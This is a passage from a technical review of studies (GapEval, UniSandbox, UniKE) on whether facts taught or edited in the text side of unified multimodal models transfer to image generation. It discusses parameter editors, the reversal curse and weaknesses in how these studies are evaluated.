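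The remaining model, Show-o, uses one transformer for both tasks and did receive one-sided training, so its lack of transfer is the hardest to explain by architecture. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, found that skills such as counting transferred consistently in models with a fully shared transformer and a single visual encoder, but little or not at all in loosely coupled designs. OmniGen2's result fits that pattern better than Show-o's does. But facts may transfer differently from skills, because a model can practice counting on any set of objects, while a swapped name applies to a single pair.

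Other results make a complete separation unlikely. *Are Unified Vision-Language Models Necessary* (2025) reports that knowledge from generation tasks can transfer to understanding tasks, and that this happens inside the base language model. Its models trained on a mixture of both tasks, which may have given them more practice connecting the two. But *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* found some transfer to text even from training on images alone.

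### How much the scores can show

The test set may have only about 20 items, since Wang and colleagues describe about 100 items of knowledge with 20% held out. At that size, a score of 0.62 has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, and the difference between 0.62 and 0.56 is about one item. Even if none of the 20 edits had transferred, the true transfer rate could be as high as 14%.

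The held-out 20% more likely consists of separate questions and pictures about the same objects. A model taught that microwaves and rice cookers have swapped names learns nothing from this about boats and cars, so it could hardly have scored 0.89 on swaps it had never seen. With ten examples per object on each side, 20% would be about 200 test examples for 100 objects. That would make the estimates more precise, though two questions about the same microwave swap are not independent evidence. The tests would also be quite easy for the trained side because they would closely resemble its training examples.

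Another problem with the injection scores is how Wang and colleagues compared images. They used CLIP, a model that turns pictures into vectors, to measure the cosine similarity between the generated picture and a reference photograph. They argue that this "strictly penalizes" a model that fails to reproduce the new object's features. But if the object is a lighthouse, a picture of a different lighthouse, probably also by the sea, may be quite similar to the reference before the model has learned anything. The object's name can also reveal what to draw if it contains a word like "lighthouse". Wu and colleagues consider this kind of score too simple for pictures with several subjects.

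Injection may have looked milder than editing because CLIP similarity scores fall within a compressed range. If an untrained model already gets a fairly high score, a successfully trained one can't score much higher, so the difference between the trained and untrained sides shrinks. The editing tests used a yes-or-no judge, which gave the old object a score of zero. The text side of the injection test also used a yes-or-no judge, so its scores are on a different scale from the CLIP scores.

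That text judge was rather lenient. It was told to mark an answer wrong only if the subject was "entirely wrong", such as a dog in place of a cat. Its 92% agreement with human annotators was measured on GapEval, where the questions have conventional answers. That figure may not hold for edits, where the judge must accept "rice cooker" as the right name for an obvious microwave.

### Did the edits change a fact?

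Changing an apple's color leaves the word "apple" with its usual meaning. The microwave edit instead teaches the model to call microwaves "rice cookers", without teaching it anything new about how microwaves look or work. A model could fit the text examples by changing the meaning of "rice cooker", by mistaking microwaves for rice cookers, or by learning to give a certain answer to a certain kind of picture. Only a change in meaning would clearly require it to draw differently. A model that merely misidentifies microwaves in photographs can still draw one correctly when asked.

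In MC-MKE's terms, these are edits to recognition rather than to a text fact. Poor transfer here does not imply equally poor transfer for a property such as color, which an engineer is more likely to want to update. The swaps also involve some of the most common objects in any training set, so both training signals conflict with a huge number of earlier examples. A little-known object might be easier to change on both sides.

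The task also changes direction: the text examples go from a picture to a name, while the image test goes from a name to a picture. In the apple example, both the edited sentence and the drawing prompt start from the word "apple", but the GapEval edits don't train the model on what should follow from the word "microwave". Swapping the names in both directions makes the right drawing logically clear, but the model still has to reverse an association it was trained on in only one direction.

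A text-only control could show how much the reversal matters. A researcher could teach a model to give an invented name for a written description, then ask it to write the description from the name. If the model failed, the missing transfer in GapEval might come as much from reversing an association as from moving between modalities.

### Why images took longer to learn

Wang and colleagues also tracked how quickly Show-o learned the edits. Fine-tuning on text raised accuracy to about 0.8 within a few thousand steps, while fine-tuning on images took much longer to approach the same level. They take this as evidence that the two abilities rely on distinct update mechanisms.

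They relate the curves to a pattern they see among the GapEval models: gaps are narrow in weak models, wide in mid-level ones and narrower again in the strongest. Their scores fit this pattern only loosely. UniPic2, a weak model that should have a narrow gap, has a gap score of 69.0, while Show-o2, a mid-level model that should have a wide one, has 67.8.

Show-o may also learn more slowly on the image side simply because drawing is harder. It can pass the text test by changing a word or two, but to pass the image test it has to generate hundreds of image codes that together show a recognizable rice cooker. Many of the codes in a training picture depict the background or the lighting, so less of the training signal concerns the swap. Wang and colleagues point out that text tasks have more direct supervision and are less complex. So a model with one common store of knowledge could produce the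 same two curves.

The curves show that Show-o can learn to draw the swapped objects if it trains on images for long enough, so its failure to draw them after text training is not due to a lack of drawing ability. More text training might not help, because once the model gives the right answers there is little error left to change the weights. The curves come from separate training runs, one on text and one on images, so they don't show a single model whose text knowledge is ahead of its image knowledge.

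A better test for shared knowledge would compare how fast two copies of Show-o learn to draw the microwave swap, one already trained on the swap in text and one unedited. If the text-trained copy learned faster, but only for swaps it had already seen in text, then part of the edit must have reached the image side before any picture changed.

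## Teaching fictional people in text and asking for their portraits: UniSandbox

The GapEval edits had to override what the models had already learned about microwaves and boats. Niu and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching models about fictional people. This experiment is half of a test suite called UniSandbox; the other half consists of arithmetic and symbol puzzles. The researchers taught each model a character's looks and tastes through text alone, then asked for pictures that depend on those facts.

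### Ten invented people

Earlier benchmarks used prompts such as "A flower commonly gifted on Mother's Day", for which the right picture shows a carnation. Niu and colleagues point out that a wrong flower could come from a failure of knowledge, reasoning or transfer, and that a model that draws a carnation may have memorized similar training pictures. A model is unlikely to have memorized pictures of invented people, and text questions can show which facts about them it can state in text.

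UniSandbox uses ten fictional profiles, each with a gender, age group, hair color, skin color, favorite fruit and favorite flower. Kaelorix, for example, is a blond Caucasian boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. A model that guessed gender from the sound of the names would get some wrong, since Aurelius is a girl and Thalassia is a boy.

For each character, UniSandbox prepared 40 text-only question-and-answer pairs and fine-tuned the understanding side of four models on them (BLIP3-o, Qwen-Image, Janus-Pro-7B and BAGEL). Every run started from the original weights. UniSandbox trained ten versions of each model on one character each to test whether it could go from a name to a picture, and five versions on two characters each to test the opposite direction. BAGEL went through its examples 60 times and the other models 30 times. The other models trained in batches of 64, so all 40 examples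 about one character would fit in a single batch, and 30 passes may have meant only about 30 weight updates.

A model could pass the text check, which required a right answer to every question about the character, without attaching the fact to the name. A version trained only on Kaelorix could answer "strawberries" to any question about a favorite fruit, much as the fine-tuned vision-language models seemed to give "William Gibson" as the author of other books. Asking the same version about a different invented name would show whether it does this.

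### From the name to the fruit, and from the fruit to the face

In the first task, which Niu and colleagues call forward retrieval, the prompt names a character and the model has to draw one of that character's attributes. Asked for Kaelorix's favorite fruit, it should draw strawberries. In the second task, inverse search, the prompt gives attributes and the model has to draw the person. For example, if asked for a portrait of whoever likes strawberries best, it should draw a blond Caucasian boy. Niu and colleagues probably teach two characters at once because a model taught only one would have nobody else to confuse him with.

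The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captions each picture in a fixed format, then compares the caption with the profile. For a person, the caption gives skin color (from three options), hair color, age group and gender, and a portrait passes only if all four match. For a fruit or flower, the caption must name the specific kind. If any person is visible, the judge describes the person, so a picture of Kaelorix holding a strawberry would fail the question about his favorite fruit. The judge also rejects a bowl of mixed fruit.

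The scores are shares of correct pictures. In the last row, BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing.

| Model | Name to picture | Attributes to portrait | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| BAGEL | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| BAGEL, reasoning first | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

None of the four models transferred much when drawing directly, but their ranking is much less certain. All the scores are consistent with a test of 30 forward pictures (probably a portrait, a fruit and a flower for each character) and 20 inverse ones. If that was the test, BLIP3-o got eight of the 50 pictures right and Qwen-Image got four, a difference that could easily be chance.

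Even the few successes may be lucky guesses rather than transfer. Two of the ten characters have apples as their favorite fruit, and two have roses as their favorite flower. A model that had learned nothing and always drew an apple for a fruit and a rose for a flower would get four of the 30 forward pictures right, or 0.13, which is Qwen-Image's score. Niu and colleagues report no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so we can't directly measure how much guessing contributed. Guessing should produce a correct portrait much less often, because two genders, three age groups and three skin colors already give 18 combinations, before counting hair color.

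### What changes when the model writes first

BAGEL has a mode in which it writes a passage of text before it generates an image. In this mode the fine-tuned model can first write that Kaelorix's favorite fruit is strawberries, and the image side then has the word "strawberries" to work from. Forward retrieval rose from 0.10 to 0.63, or from three correct pictures to 19 if there were 30. Luck can't explain an improvement of that size. (Gao and colleagues tried the same remedy after parameter edits.)

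This result also helps explain BAGEL's low score without reasoning. The fine-tuned model had the same weights with and without reasoning, so it had the fact and could still draw the fruit or the face. It mostly failed to use the fact in a picture without first putting it into words. The other three models had no comparable run, so damage from the fine-tuning could explain some of their failures.

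BAGEL could still generate images after this text-only training, which is a little surprising because in GapEval it lost that ability after training on text questions alone. A few dozen short examples may have been too little training to cause the same loss.

Writing down stored facts before using them also helps text-only models. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then tested them on questions that required a small operation on a stored fact. For one question, the model had to say which of two people had studied the subject placed higher in a made-up ranking. The models could recall people's subjects almost perfectly. Yet after fine-tuning on examples from 50,000 people, a model that answered directly was right only 53.9% of the time (guessing gives 50.5%), while one that first wrote down the two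 subjects was right 99.6% of the time. Drawing Kaelorix's favorite fruit also requires using a stored fact without stating it, so BAGEL's difficulty may come partly from a general weakness of language models and only partly from crossing into images.

### The reversal curse

Reasoning first did little for inverse search, which scored only 0.15, probably three of 20 portraits. Niu and colleagues attribute this to the reversal curse, in which language models that learn a fact in one order tend to fail when asked for it in the other.

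The name comes from *The Reversal Curse*, in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. After training on sentences like "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could give the name from the description with 96.7% accuracy, but the description from the name with only 0.1% accuracy. For facts taught with the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and zero in reverse. When tested in reverse, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Paraphrases, larger models and extra examples of other facts in both orders made no difference. But a model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt.

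That exception explains why writing things out helps in only one direction. The model trained on going from "Kaelorix" to "strawberries", so if the prompt contains "Kaelorix", it can write "strawberries" and then draw as usual. If the prompt contains "strawberries", the model must first write "Kaelorix". The rest should be easy after that, but the model can't produce the name, however much it reasons.

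Allen-Zhu and Li found the same problem on a larger scale. When they gave a model all six recorded attributes of a person and asked for only the first name, accuracy stayed near zero unless the training text had put some attributes before the name. Writing out intermediate steps did help in one case they found, where GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the text for that number. This works because online copies of the Bible have verse numbers both before and after the text, so each step follows an order the model has seen. A UniSandbox model with two characters could in principle do something similar by recalling each person's favorite fruit and picking the match, but it would first have to list the people it has learned about without being given their names.

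*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the curse. It proves, for a simplified model, that training on forward facts leaves the block of weights needed for the reverse direction at exactly zero. The right answer then ties with every other candidate, which fits what Berglund and colleagues measured. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) find that a model learns the reverse direction only if its training makes it predict the source entity, in this case "Kaelorix". Even then, the model seems to store the two directions separately rather than as one fact it can read either way.

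The practical remedy is to write the training text in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, automate this by training on each text a second time with the word order reversed and entity names left intact. For UniSandbox, a few sentences such as "The person who likes strawberries best is Kaelorix" might be enough to let the reasoning step find the name. But if Coda-Forno and colleagues are right about separate entries, changing Kaelorix's favorite fruit later would mean changing both entries.

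It is unclear how much of the low inverse score is due to the reversal curse. Inverse search always asks for a portrait, which has four attributes to get right, while the forward task probably included fruits and flowers, which have only one. If the 30 forward pictures were ten of each kind, BAGEL could have got 19 right without a correct portrait, and its low inverse score might then reflect the difficulty of portraits more than that of reversal. Inverse search also takes two steps, from the fruit to the person and from the person to their looks, and Wen and colleagues found that vision-language models often fail to chain facts they know separately. Separate scores for forward portraits and for naming the character from the fruit in text would help distinguish these explanations. If the model can't name the character who likes strawberries, its failure to draw him isn't evidence about transfer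 between modalities.

### What the query tokens hold

BLIP3-o scored best without written reasoning, and Niu and colleagues looked for an explanation in its query tokens, which condition the generator. Later queries can use information that earlier ones extracted from the prompt, so the queries might carry out internally the kind of reasoning that BAGEL writes out.

To test this idea, Niu and colleagues decoded the hidden state at each query position into probabilities over the model's vocabulary. For a prompt requesting Kaelorix's favorite fruit, they added up the probabilities of words for the target ("strawberries", "strawberry", "berry") and, separately, of words for his other attributes ("kid", "child", "male"). The other attributes were prominent in the middle queries, while the target emerged in the later ones and peaked at the last. They describe this as an implicit form of step-by-step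 reasoning, in which the model first locates the character and then retrieves the fruit.

The decoding shows that information about strawberries, which the model learned only from text, was present in the signal for the image generator. This matters because a text edit could have left that signal unchanged. The decoding is weaker evidence of reasoning. Being a boy doesn't imply a taste for strawberries, so the model doesn't need "kid" as a step toward the answer. It learned all of Kaelorix's attributes together, and his name may call up all of them, some more strongly at one position than at another.

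Decoding also doesn't show that the middle queries contribute anything to the last one. This could be tested, for example, by blanking out the middle queries and checking whether "strawberries" disappears from the last one and from the picture. Similar tests on vision-language models that reason in hidden states have had mixed results. In *UniVLR* (2026), setting the hidden reasoning states to zero lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 58.8 to 53.2, so the states mattered somewhat. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) also intervened on such states and concluded that they hardly help.

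Reading the queries as words may not show what the generator would draw from them, either. BLIP3-o drew only a fifth of the forward pictures correctly, so queries that contain "strawberries" may often fail to produce a picture of strawberries. A method in *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) uses the model's own image generator to turn hidden states into images, and can show the connecting object in a two-step question. Applying it to the queries might show whether the generator would draw a blond boy from the middle ones.

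Comparing BLIP3-o with the other models is a poor test of queries because the four models differ in many other ways. *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison that kept the same frozen language model and changed only how it conditioned the generator. Queries and last-layer hidden states both scored 0.78 on GenEval, a test of following prompts. On WISE, a benchmark of pictures that require world knowledge (unrelated to the editing method of that name), queries scored 0.55 and hidden states 0.48. Queries therefore seem to give the generator somewhat better access to what a language model knows from pretraining. It is not yet known whether this advantage extends to facts added later.

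Learned tokens can also carry a new fact. In *UniCTokens*, An, Yang and colleagues (2025) personalize Show-o with a few photographs of a person, pet or object and some facts that the photographs don't show, such as that its favorite hat is red. They store what the model learns in new tokens, some of which they use in both text questions and image prompts. When a user asks for a picture of the subject in its favorite hat, these shared tokens bring the information into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it from its ordinary weights. But when they trained the shared tokens directly on generating images, understanding got much worse, so they added separate tokens for generation.

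### Can a model learn to skip the writing?

The other half of UniSandbox offers some evidence that it can. On puzzles such as drawing as many erasers as 3 − 2, BAGEL also failed when it drew directly and did much better when it reasoned first. In a method they call STARS, Niu and colleagues had BAGEL produce pictures with reasoning, kept those that its own understanding side judged correct, deleted the written reasoning, and fine-tuned it to go straight from prompt to picture. On the simplest symbol puzzles, where the prompt states what each symbol stands for, the score for direct drawing rose from 0 to 0.69. Training on the harder puzzles alone failed, but starting with the easy ones and working up brought scores on the hardest to 0.27.

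STARS was tried only on reasoning tasks, and it isn't obvious how it would apply to injected facts. A model can use arithmetic learned from one prompt on another, but training on pictures made from prompts about Kaelorix would directly teach the image side that he likes strawberries. The model would then draw the right fruit because it had trained on pictures of it, not because the fact had transferred from text. A fair test would teach one model all ten characters in text, apply STARS to nine of them, and ask the model to draw the tenth's favorite fruit.

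## Editing facts in text and checking the pictures: the UniKE benchmark

UniSandbox added a few new facts by fine-tuning. For their UniKE benchmark, Gao and colleagues (ICML 2026) instead used parameter editors to replace facts about familiar objects and real people, places and companies, then asked the edited models for pictures. The benchmark has 2,971 edits, and they applied three editors (MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit) to three unified models (Ovis-U1, BLIP3-o and OmniGen2). The edited models often gave the new answer in text but drew it at most about a fifth of the time.

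### How a parameter editor writes a fact

All three editors treat the feed-forward block in each transformer layer as a memory. The block processes each token separately. It first turns the token's hidden state into a vector k, the key. A weight matrix W then turns the key into another vector, the value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. On this view, the key for "apple" identifies the subject, and the value supplies some of the model's stored information about apples, such as that they are red. An editor changes a fact by changing W so that the same key produces a different value.

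Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT. To make apples blue, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a new hidden state for the word "apple" that makes the model complete "The color of the apple is" with "blue". It puts random text in front of the sentence during this search, so that the result works in more than one context. It then changes W in several middle layers so that together they produce the new hidden state. In each layer, it looks for the matrix W that minimizes

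Σ(old facts) ‖Wk − v‖² + Σ(new facts) ‖Wk − v‖².

The first sum keeps the old keys tied to their old values, and the second ties the new keys to their new values. The solution adds to the original matrix W₀ the change

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

K₁ contains the keys of the edited facts, one per column. R = V₁ − W₀K₁ is the difference between the values these keys should produce and the ones they produce now. Nobody has a list of every fact a model holds, so MEMIT estimates C₀, which represents the old keys, from a sample of ordinary text. It multiplies the estimate by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, as pursuing the same goal but requiring the new key to produce its new value exactly. MEMIT's least-squares version allows small errors and can write many facts at once.

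For a single edit with key k₁ and required change r, the formula implies that a token with key k has its value changed by

Δk = r · (k₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k) / (1 + k₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k₁).

Tokens whose keys resemble the edited token's key therefore receive more of the change. The word "apple" in "a studio photo of an apple" probably has a similar key, so the edit should also affect the image prompt. But MEMIT computes r only to make the model write "blue", and r may not have the same effect on an image generator.

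PMET changes how MEMIT computes and distributes the update. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *PMET* that the hidden state MEMIT optimizes also contains the attention block's output, which the feed-forward weights should not have to reproduce. PMET adjusts both the attention and feed-forward outputs during the search but writes only the feed-forward part into the weights. It also puts more of the change into the first edited layers. With five edited layers, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT assigns the first layer a fifth of the change and PMET assigns it 1/√5, or about 45%. After 10,000 edits to the text-only model GPT-J, PMET succeeded on 92.8% of reworded prompts and MEMIT on 88.6%, but PMET did slightly more damage to facts about similar subjects.

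Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect old facts more strictly. They collect the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions that these keys hardly use, known as the null space. A matrix P projects any change onto those directions, so that PK₀ ≈ 0 and

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀.

The layer then gives almost the same output for the protected facts, whatever Δ is. The full update is

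Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits and I is the identity matrix. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited facts and MEMIT on 65.7%. On GPT-J, both succeeded on more than 98%, so MEMIT's weakness depends on the model.

Fang and colleagues had not tried AlphaEdit on multimodal models, and Gao and colleagues found that they had to weaken it for two of theirs, BLIP3-o and OmniGen2. In these models, the edited layers also prepare the conditioning signal for the image generator, which may leave fewer unused directions for an edit. The standard projection, P, could therefore restrict the edits too much and degrade the models' output. Gao and colleagues replaced P with αP + (1 − α)I, which lets part of each change bypass the projection. They set α to 0.7 for BLIP3-o and 0.6 for OmniGen2, partly to keep image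 generation stable.

### From a blue apple to blue apple sauce

UniKE's 964 attribute edits, proposed by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, change an object's color, material, shape, size or pattern. Its 2,007 relation edits come from two text-only knowledge-editing benchmarks, CounterFact and MQuAKE, and change an affiliation, creator, location or occupation. Gao and colleagues removed relations that a picture can't easily show, such as citizenship and native language.

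Each test case includes a sentence to complete, the old and new answers, and an image prompt. It also has a question about the generated image and a statement that the image must satisfy. The prompt describes the scene without revealing either answer. For example, it may ask for a close-up of a motorcycle that clearly shows the maker's logo. The logo in the generated image must then read "Porsche".

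The attribute edits go through up to four stages of increasing difficulty. Blue apples could go through them as follows (the wording is illustrative):

| Stage | Cases | Sentence to complete | Image prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The object itself | 959 | The color of the apple is | A studio photo of an apple |
| 2. A realistic setting | 874 | The color of the apple on the orchard tree is | An apple on a tree in a sunny orchard |
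| 3. A scene with several things | 858 | The color of the apple beside the bananas is | A customer at a market stall reaching past bananas for an apple |
| 4. A derived product | 837 | The color of the apple sauce is | A bowl of apple sauce on a kitchen table |

Some edits have fewer than four stages because Gao and colleagues dropped any stage whose result would not be visible in a picture. The 3,528 attribute cases and 2,007 relation cases total 5,535.

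Stage 3 is meant to test whether the model applies the new color to the right object, but it only partly does so. The judge checks a statement about the apple alone, so a picture in which the bananas are also blue would pass.

Stage 4 assumes that a product inherits the edited attribute, which is more reasonable for some products than for others. Tomato sauce, one of the examples in Gao and colleagues' instructions to Gemini, is red because tomatoes are red. But red apples make pale sauce because their flesh is pale, so a model that has learned that apples are blue might reasonably still draw pale sauce. Stage 4 also requires the model to reason with the new fact, which edited models may not be able to do even in text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models edited with PMET or MEMIT cannot do so.

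### What the edited models drew

For the main results, Gao and colleagues gave each edited model the image prompt alone. In the table, "text" is the percentage of edits for which the model's completion began with the right token, and "image" is the percentage of pictures that the judge accepted.

| Model and editor | Attributes, text | Attributes, image | Relations, text | Relations, image | Overall, text | Overall, image |
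|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1, MEMIT | 49.0 | 7.4 | 65.0 | 9.3 | 59.8 | 8.7 |
| Ovis-U1, PMET | 55.2 | 8.7 | 80.3 | 10.2 | 72.2 | 9.7 |
| Ovis-U1, AlphaEdit | 38.7 | 7.1 | 77.2 | 7.6 | 64.7 | 7.4 |
| BLIP3-o, MEMIT | 51.8 | 12.3 | 77.0 | 16.5 | 68.9 | 15.2 |
| BLIP3-o, PMET | 50.9 | 13.4 | 88.4 | 21.0 | 76.3 | 18.5 |
| BLIP3-o, AlphaEdit (softened) | 51.6 | 13.2 | 90.4 | 17.5 | 77.9 | 16.1 |
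| OmniGen2, MEMIT | 34.4 | 5.7 | 69.7 | 10.2 | 58.3 | 8.7 |
| OmniGen2, PMET | 48.3 | 7.9 | 89.5 | 13.1 | 76.2 | 11.4 |
| OmniGen2, AlphaEdit (softened) | 43.8 | 8.0 | 91.9 | 13.2 | 76.4 | 11.5 |

Gao and colleagues' abstract contrasts a text score of about 92% with an image score of 18.5%, but these figures come from different models and different sets of edits. The 92% is OmniGen2's text score on relation edits with AlphaEdit, and the matching image score is 13.2%. The 18.5% is BLIP3-o's overall image score with PMET, and the matching text score is 76.3%. Both gaps are large, but OmniGen2's is wider than the one in the abstract and BLIP3-o's is narrower.

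Gao and colleagues don't report how often the same edit succeeded in both text and pictures. BLIP3-o's scores of 76.3 for text and 18.5 for pictures therefore don't show that a quarter of its successful text edits carried over, because some of the accepted pictures may belong to edits that failed in text.

Image scores depended more on the model than on the editor. BLIP3-o and OmniGen2 had almost identical text scores after editing with PMET, but BLIP3-o's image score was 7 points higher. Each overall score is based on about 3,000 cases, so a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Several differences between editors, such as the 0.1 points between PMET and AlphaEdit on OmniGen2, are too small to mean much.

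Relation edits scored higher than attribute edits in both text and pictures. But the ratio of picture score to text score was slightly higher for attribute edits in all nine combinations of model and editor. Gao and colleagues suggest that attributes are harder to edit in text but often easier to show in a picture. For example, showing that an apple is blue only requires the right color, while showing a new location may require a recognizable landmark.

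The attribute columns seem to cover only Stage 1, because the overall scores match a weighted average of 959 attribute cases and 2,007 relation cases, and Stage 1 has 959 cases. So the table shows how often the models drew a blue apple by itself, but not how well they would draw the orchard, the market stall or the sauce directly.

### Which facts are easy to draw

Gao and colleagues report image scores by stage and category only for runs in which the model wrote out the fact before drawing. Even with that help, image scores were about 35–40% lower in the later stages than in Stage 1.

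Size was the easiest attribute for all three models. Every size prompt includes a second object, and the picture passes if, for example, an ant looks much larger than a shoe. The second object gives the model and the judge a definite point of comparison, but it may also make the test easier to pass by accident, because an ant in the foreground of a close-up could look enormous.

Shape was the hardest attribute. The models could often state the new shape in writing but not draw it. Patterns were also difficult, while color and material were of intermediate difficulty.

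Occupation was the easiest relation, probably because a uniform or a tool can show it. Location and affiliation depend on details such as architecture, logos or team symbols, which a generator may leave out or draw unclearly. Creator was among the hardest, although its text scores were high. A picture rarely shows who made something unless it includes a legible name or logo, and the model may have stored the new maker correctly but be unable to draw the lettering.

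These differences therefore reflect drawing ability as well as transfer. Gao and colleagues do not report a control run in which the image prompt itself stated the new fact.

### What counts as a success in text

The text score is lenient in one respect because it depends only on the first token. If an edit moves a landmark to New Zealand, a model that continues the sentence with "New York" may still count as correct, since both names can begin with the token "New". Anything after a correct first token, including a return to the old fact, doesn't affect the score.

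Scoring only the first token probably matters less for attributes, whose new values are often single words such as "blue", than for relations, whose answers are often names. This looser test may explain part of the advantage of relation edits in text. OmniGen2 scored 92% on the first token, but when it had to write out the edited relation before drawing, the complete new answer appeared in 69% of cases.

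In text-only models, the measured success of an edit can depend heavily on the test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual checks with ordinary question answering. The usual checks feed the model the correct answer token by token and cut its output to the length of that answer, which hides mistakes it would make on its own. For single MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, switching to ordinary question answering lowered measured success from 99.8% to 88.2% on CounterFact and from 96.7% to 64.9% on a set of questions the model had originally got wrong. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) describes the same problem in a small vision-language model. An edit for reading Arabic handwriting improved the score when the model received the correct earlier tokens, but lowered it slightly when the model had to generate the whole answer.

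Even a complete answer may show only a shallow association. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English instead of French. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed such negated prompts on all four datasets, and with every method the models did much worse when they had to judge the new fact true or false. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits tie the name to the new answer largely regardless of the words in between.

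In UniKE, most text edits failed when the setting changed. The text score for attributes fell by about 70% from Stage 1 to Stage 2, even though the Stage 2 sentences still named both the object and the attribute. When an edit depends this much on one wording, little of it can transfer to a picture.

Part of this drop comes from how Gao and colleagues built and scored the benchmark. They divided the scores for every stage by the number of Stage 1 cases, but only 874 of the 959 edits have a Stage 2, so a model that did equally well in both stages would still appear to lose 9%. Size edits also require a different answer after the first stage. For example, the edited sentence describes an ant as "colossal", but the question in the later stages is whether the ant or the shoe is larger, and the expected answer is "ant".

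The drop still makes the apparent gap between text and pictures smaller. Across the nine combinations of model and editor, the average text score for attributes was 47% in Stage 1, so a 70% drop leaves about 14%. The average image score for attributes was 9%. An image prompt is at least as far from the edited wording as a Stage 2 sentence, so pictures may lag only slightly behind text when neither test reuses that wording.

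However, some edits that failed in Stage 2 were still in the model. When the model had to write out the fact before drawing, its written answers were only about a tenth less accurate in Stage 2 than in Stage 1, and the missing cases could explain nearly all of that drop. So the model could produce many of the new facts when asked the right question, but an image prompt that never mentions color does little to elicit them.

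### No baseline, and thousands of edits in a row

Gao and colleagues do not report how often the unedited models would have passed the picture test. The omission matters most for relation edits, which make up two thirds of the overall score. Suppose an edit moves a building from Russia to Ukraine. The picture has to show clearly Ukrainian architecture and signs, but the judge might accept the unedited model's picture of a Russian street. If the unedited Ovis-U1 passed 5% of the relation cases by luck, about half of its best image score on relations would not come from editing.

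Text-editing papers usually include this baseline. In the AlphaEdit experiments, for example, LLaMA3 got 37% on one of the two benchmarks before any edits. UniKE's filters also don't check whether each model gave the old answer before the edit. Some people and companies in the relation edits may be so obscure that the model had no fact to replace, which would make the edit an injection.

As in GapEval, a picture can fail without showing the old fact, although Gao and colleagues write in a plain-language summary for the conference that the apple "still comes out red". Their judge, Qwen3-VL, must describe each picture before giving a verdict, so searching those descriptions for the old answers would give a first estimate of how often the old facts persisted.

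All the experiments use sequential editing, in which each edit starts from the model that the previous edits produced. This is closer to how a company might maintain a model, but side effects can build up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT increasingly damaged related facts as edits to GPT-J accumulated. Yang and colleagues found that average success across the editors they tested fell to about 10% after 1,000 sequential edits, under their stricter test. OmniGen2's 92% on relations may not mean that it held up better, because Gao and colleagues don't say whether they tested each edit immediately or after all the others. An immediate test would not show whether later edits had erased an earlier one.

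The accumulated edits could also have made the model worse at drawing, which would make it fail more picture tests even if the new facts reach its image generator. Gao and colleagues report no scores for unrelated image prompts, which would show such damage, and no runs with one edit at a time. Applying a few hundred of the edits one at a time, each to a fresh copy of the model, would show how much of the low image score comes from accumulating edits.

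## Why an edit that changes the answer can leave the picture unchanged

Gao and colleagues also measured what their edits did inside the models. They attribute the low image scores to a difference in what an edit must do to change text and images. To change the text answer, an editor only has to raise the score of "blue" above that of "red" when the model picks its next word. The apple in the picture turns blue only if the edit changes the conditioning signal enough, and in a way the generator responds to.

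The signal might lack the new color because Ovis-U1 and OmniGen2 condition their generators on hidden states from the end of the language model, where the states mostly serve to predict the next word. After "a studio photo of an apple", the next word is more likely to be "on" than a color, so the states may hold little about color even when the text edit has worked. If the prompt contains the word "blue", that word has its own hidden states, and the generator was trained on many like them.

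### How far the edits moved the signal

Gao and colleagues used two measures of change. The cosine offset compares the directions of two vectors:

Δ(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The relative drift is the size of the change divided by the size of the original signal:

r = ‖C_edited − C_original‖ / ‖C_original‖,

where C contains the hidden states for the whole prompt.

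Suppose the hidden state for "apple" has only two numbers, and an edit changes it from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the offset is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The change is (1, −1), which has length 1.41, so the drift is 1.41/5 = 0.28. If the edit had doubled the state to (6, 8), the offset would be 0 and the drift 1.

The measurements below come from 100 sampled cases edited with PMET. The last two rows give the image scores from the full benchmark.

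| | Ovis-U1 | BLIP3-o | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
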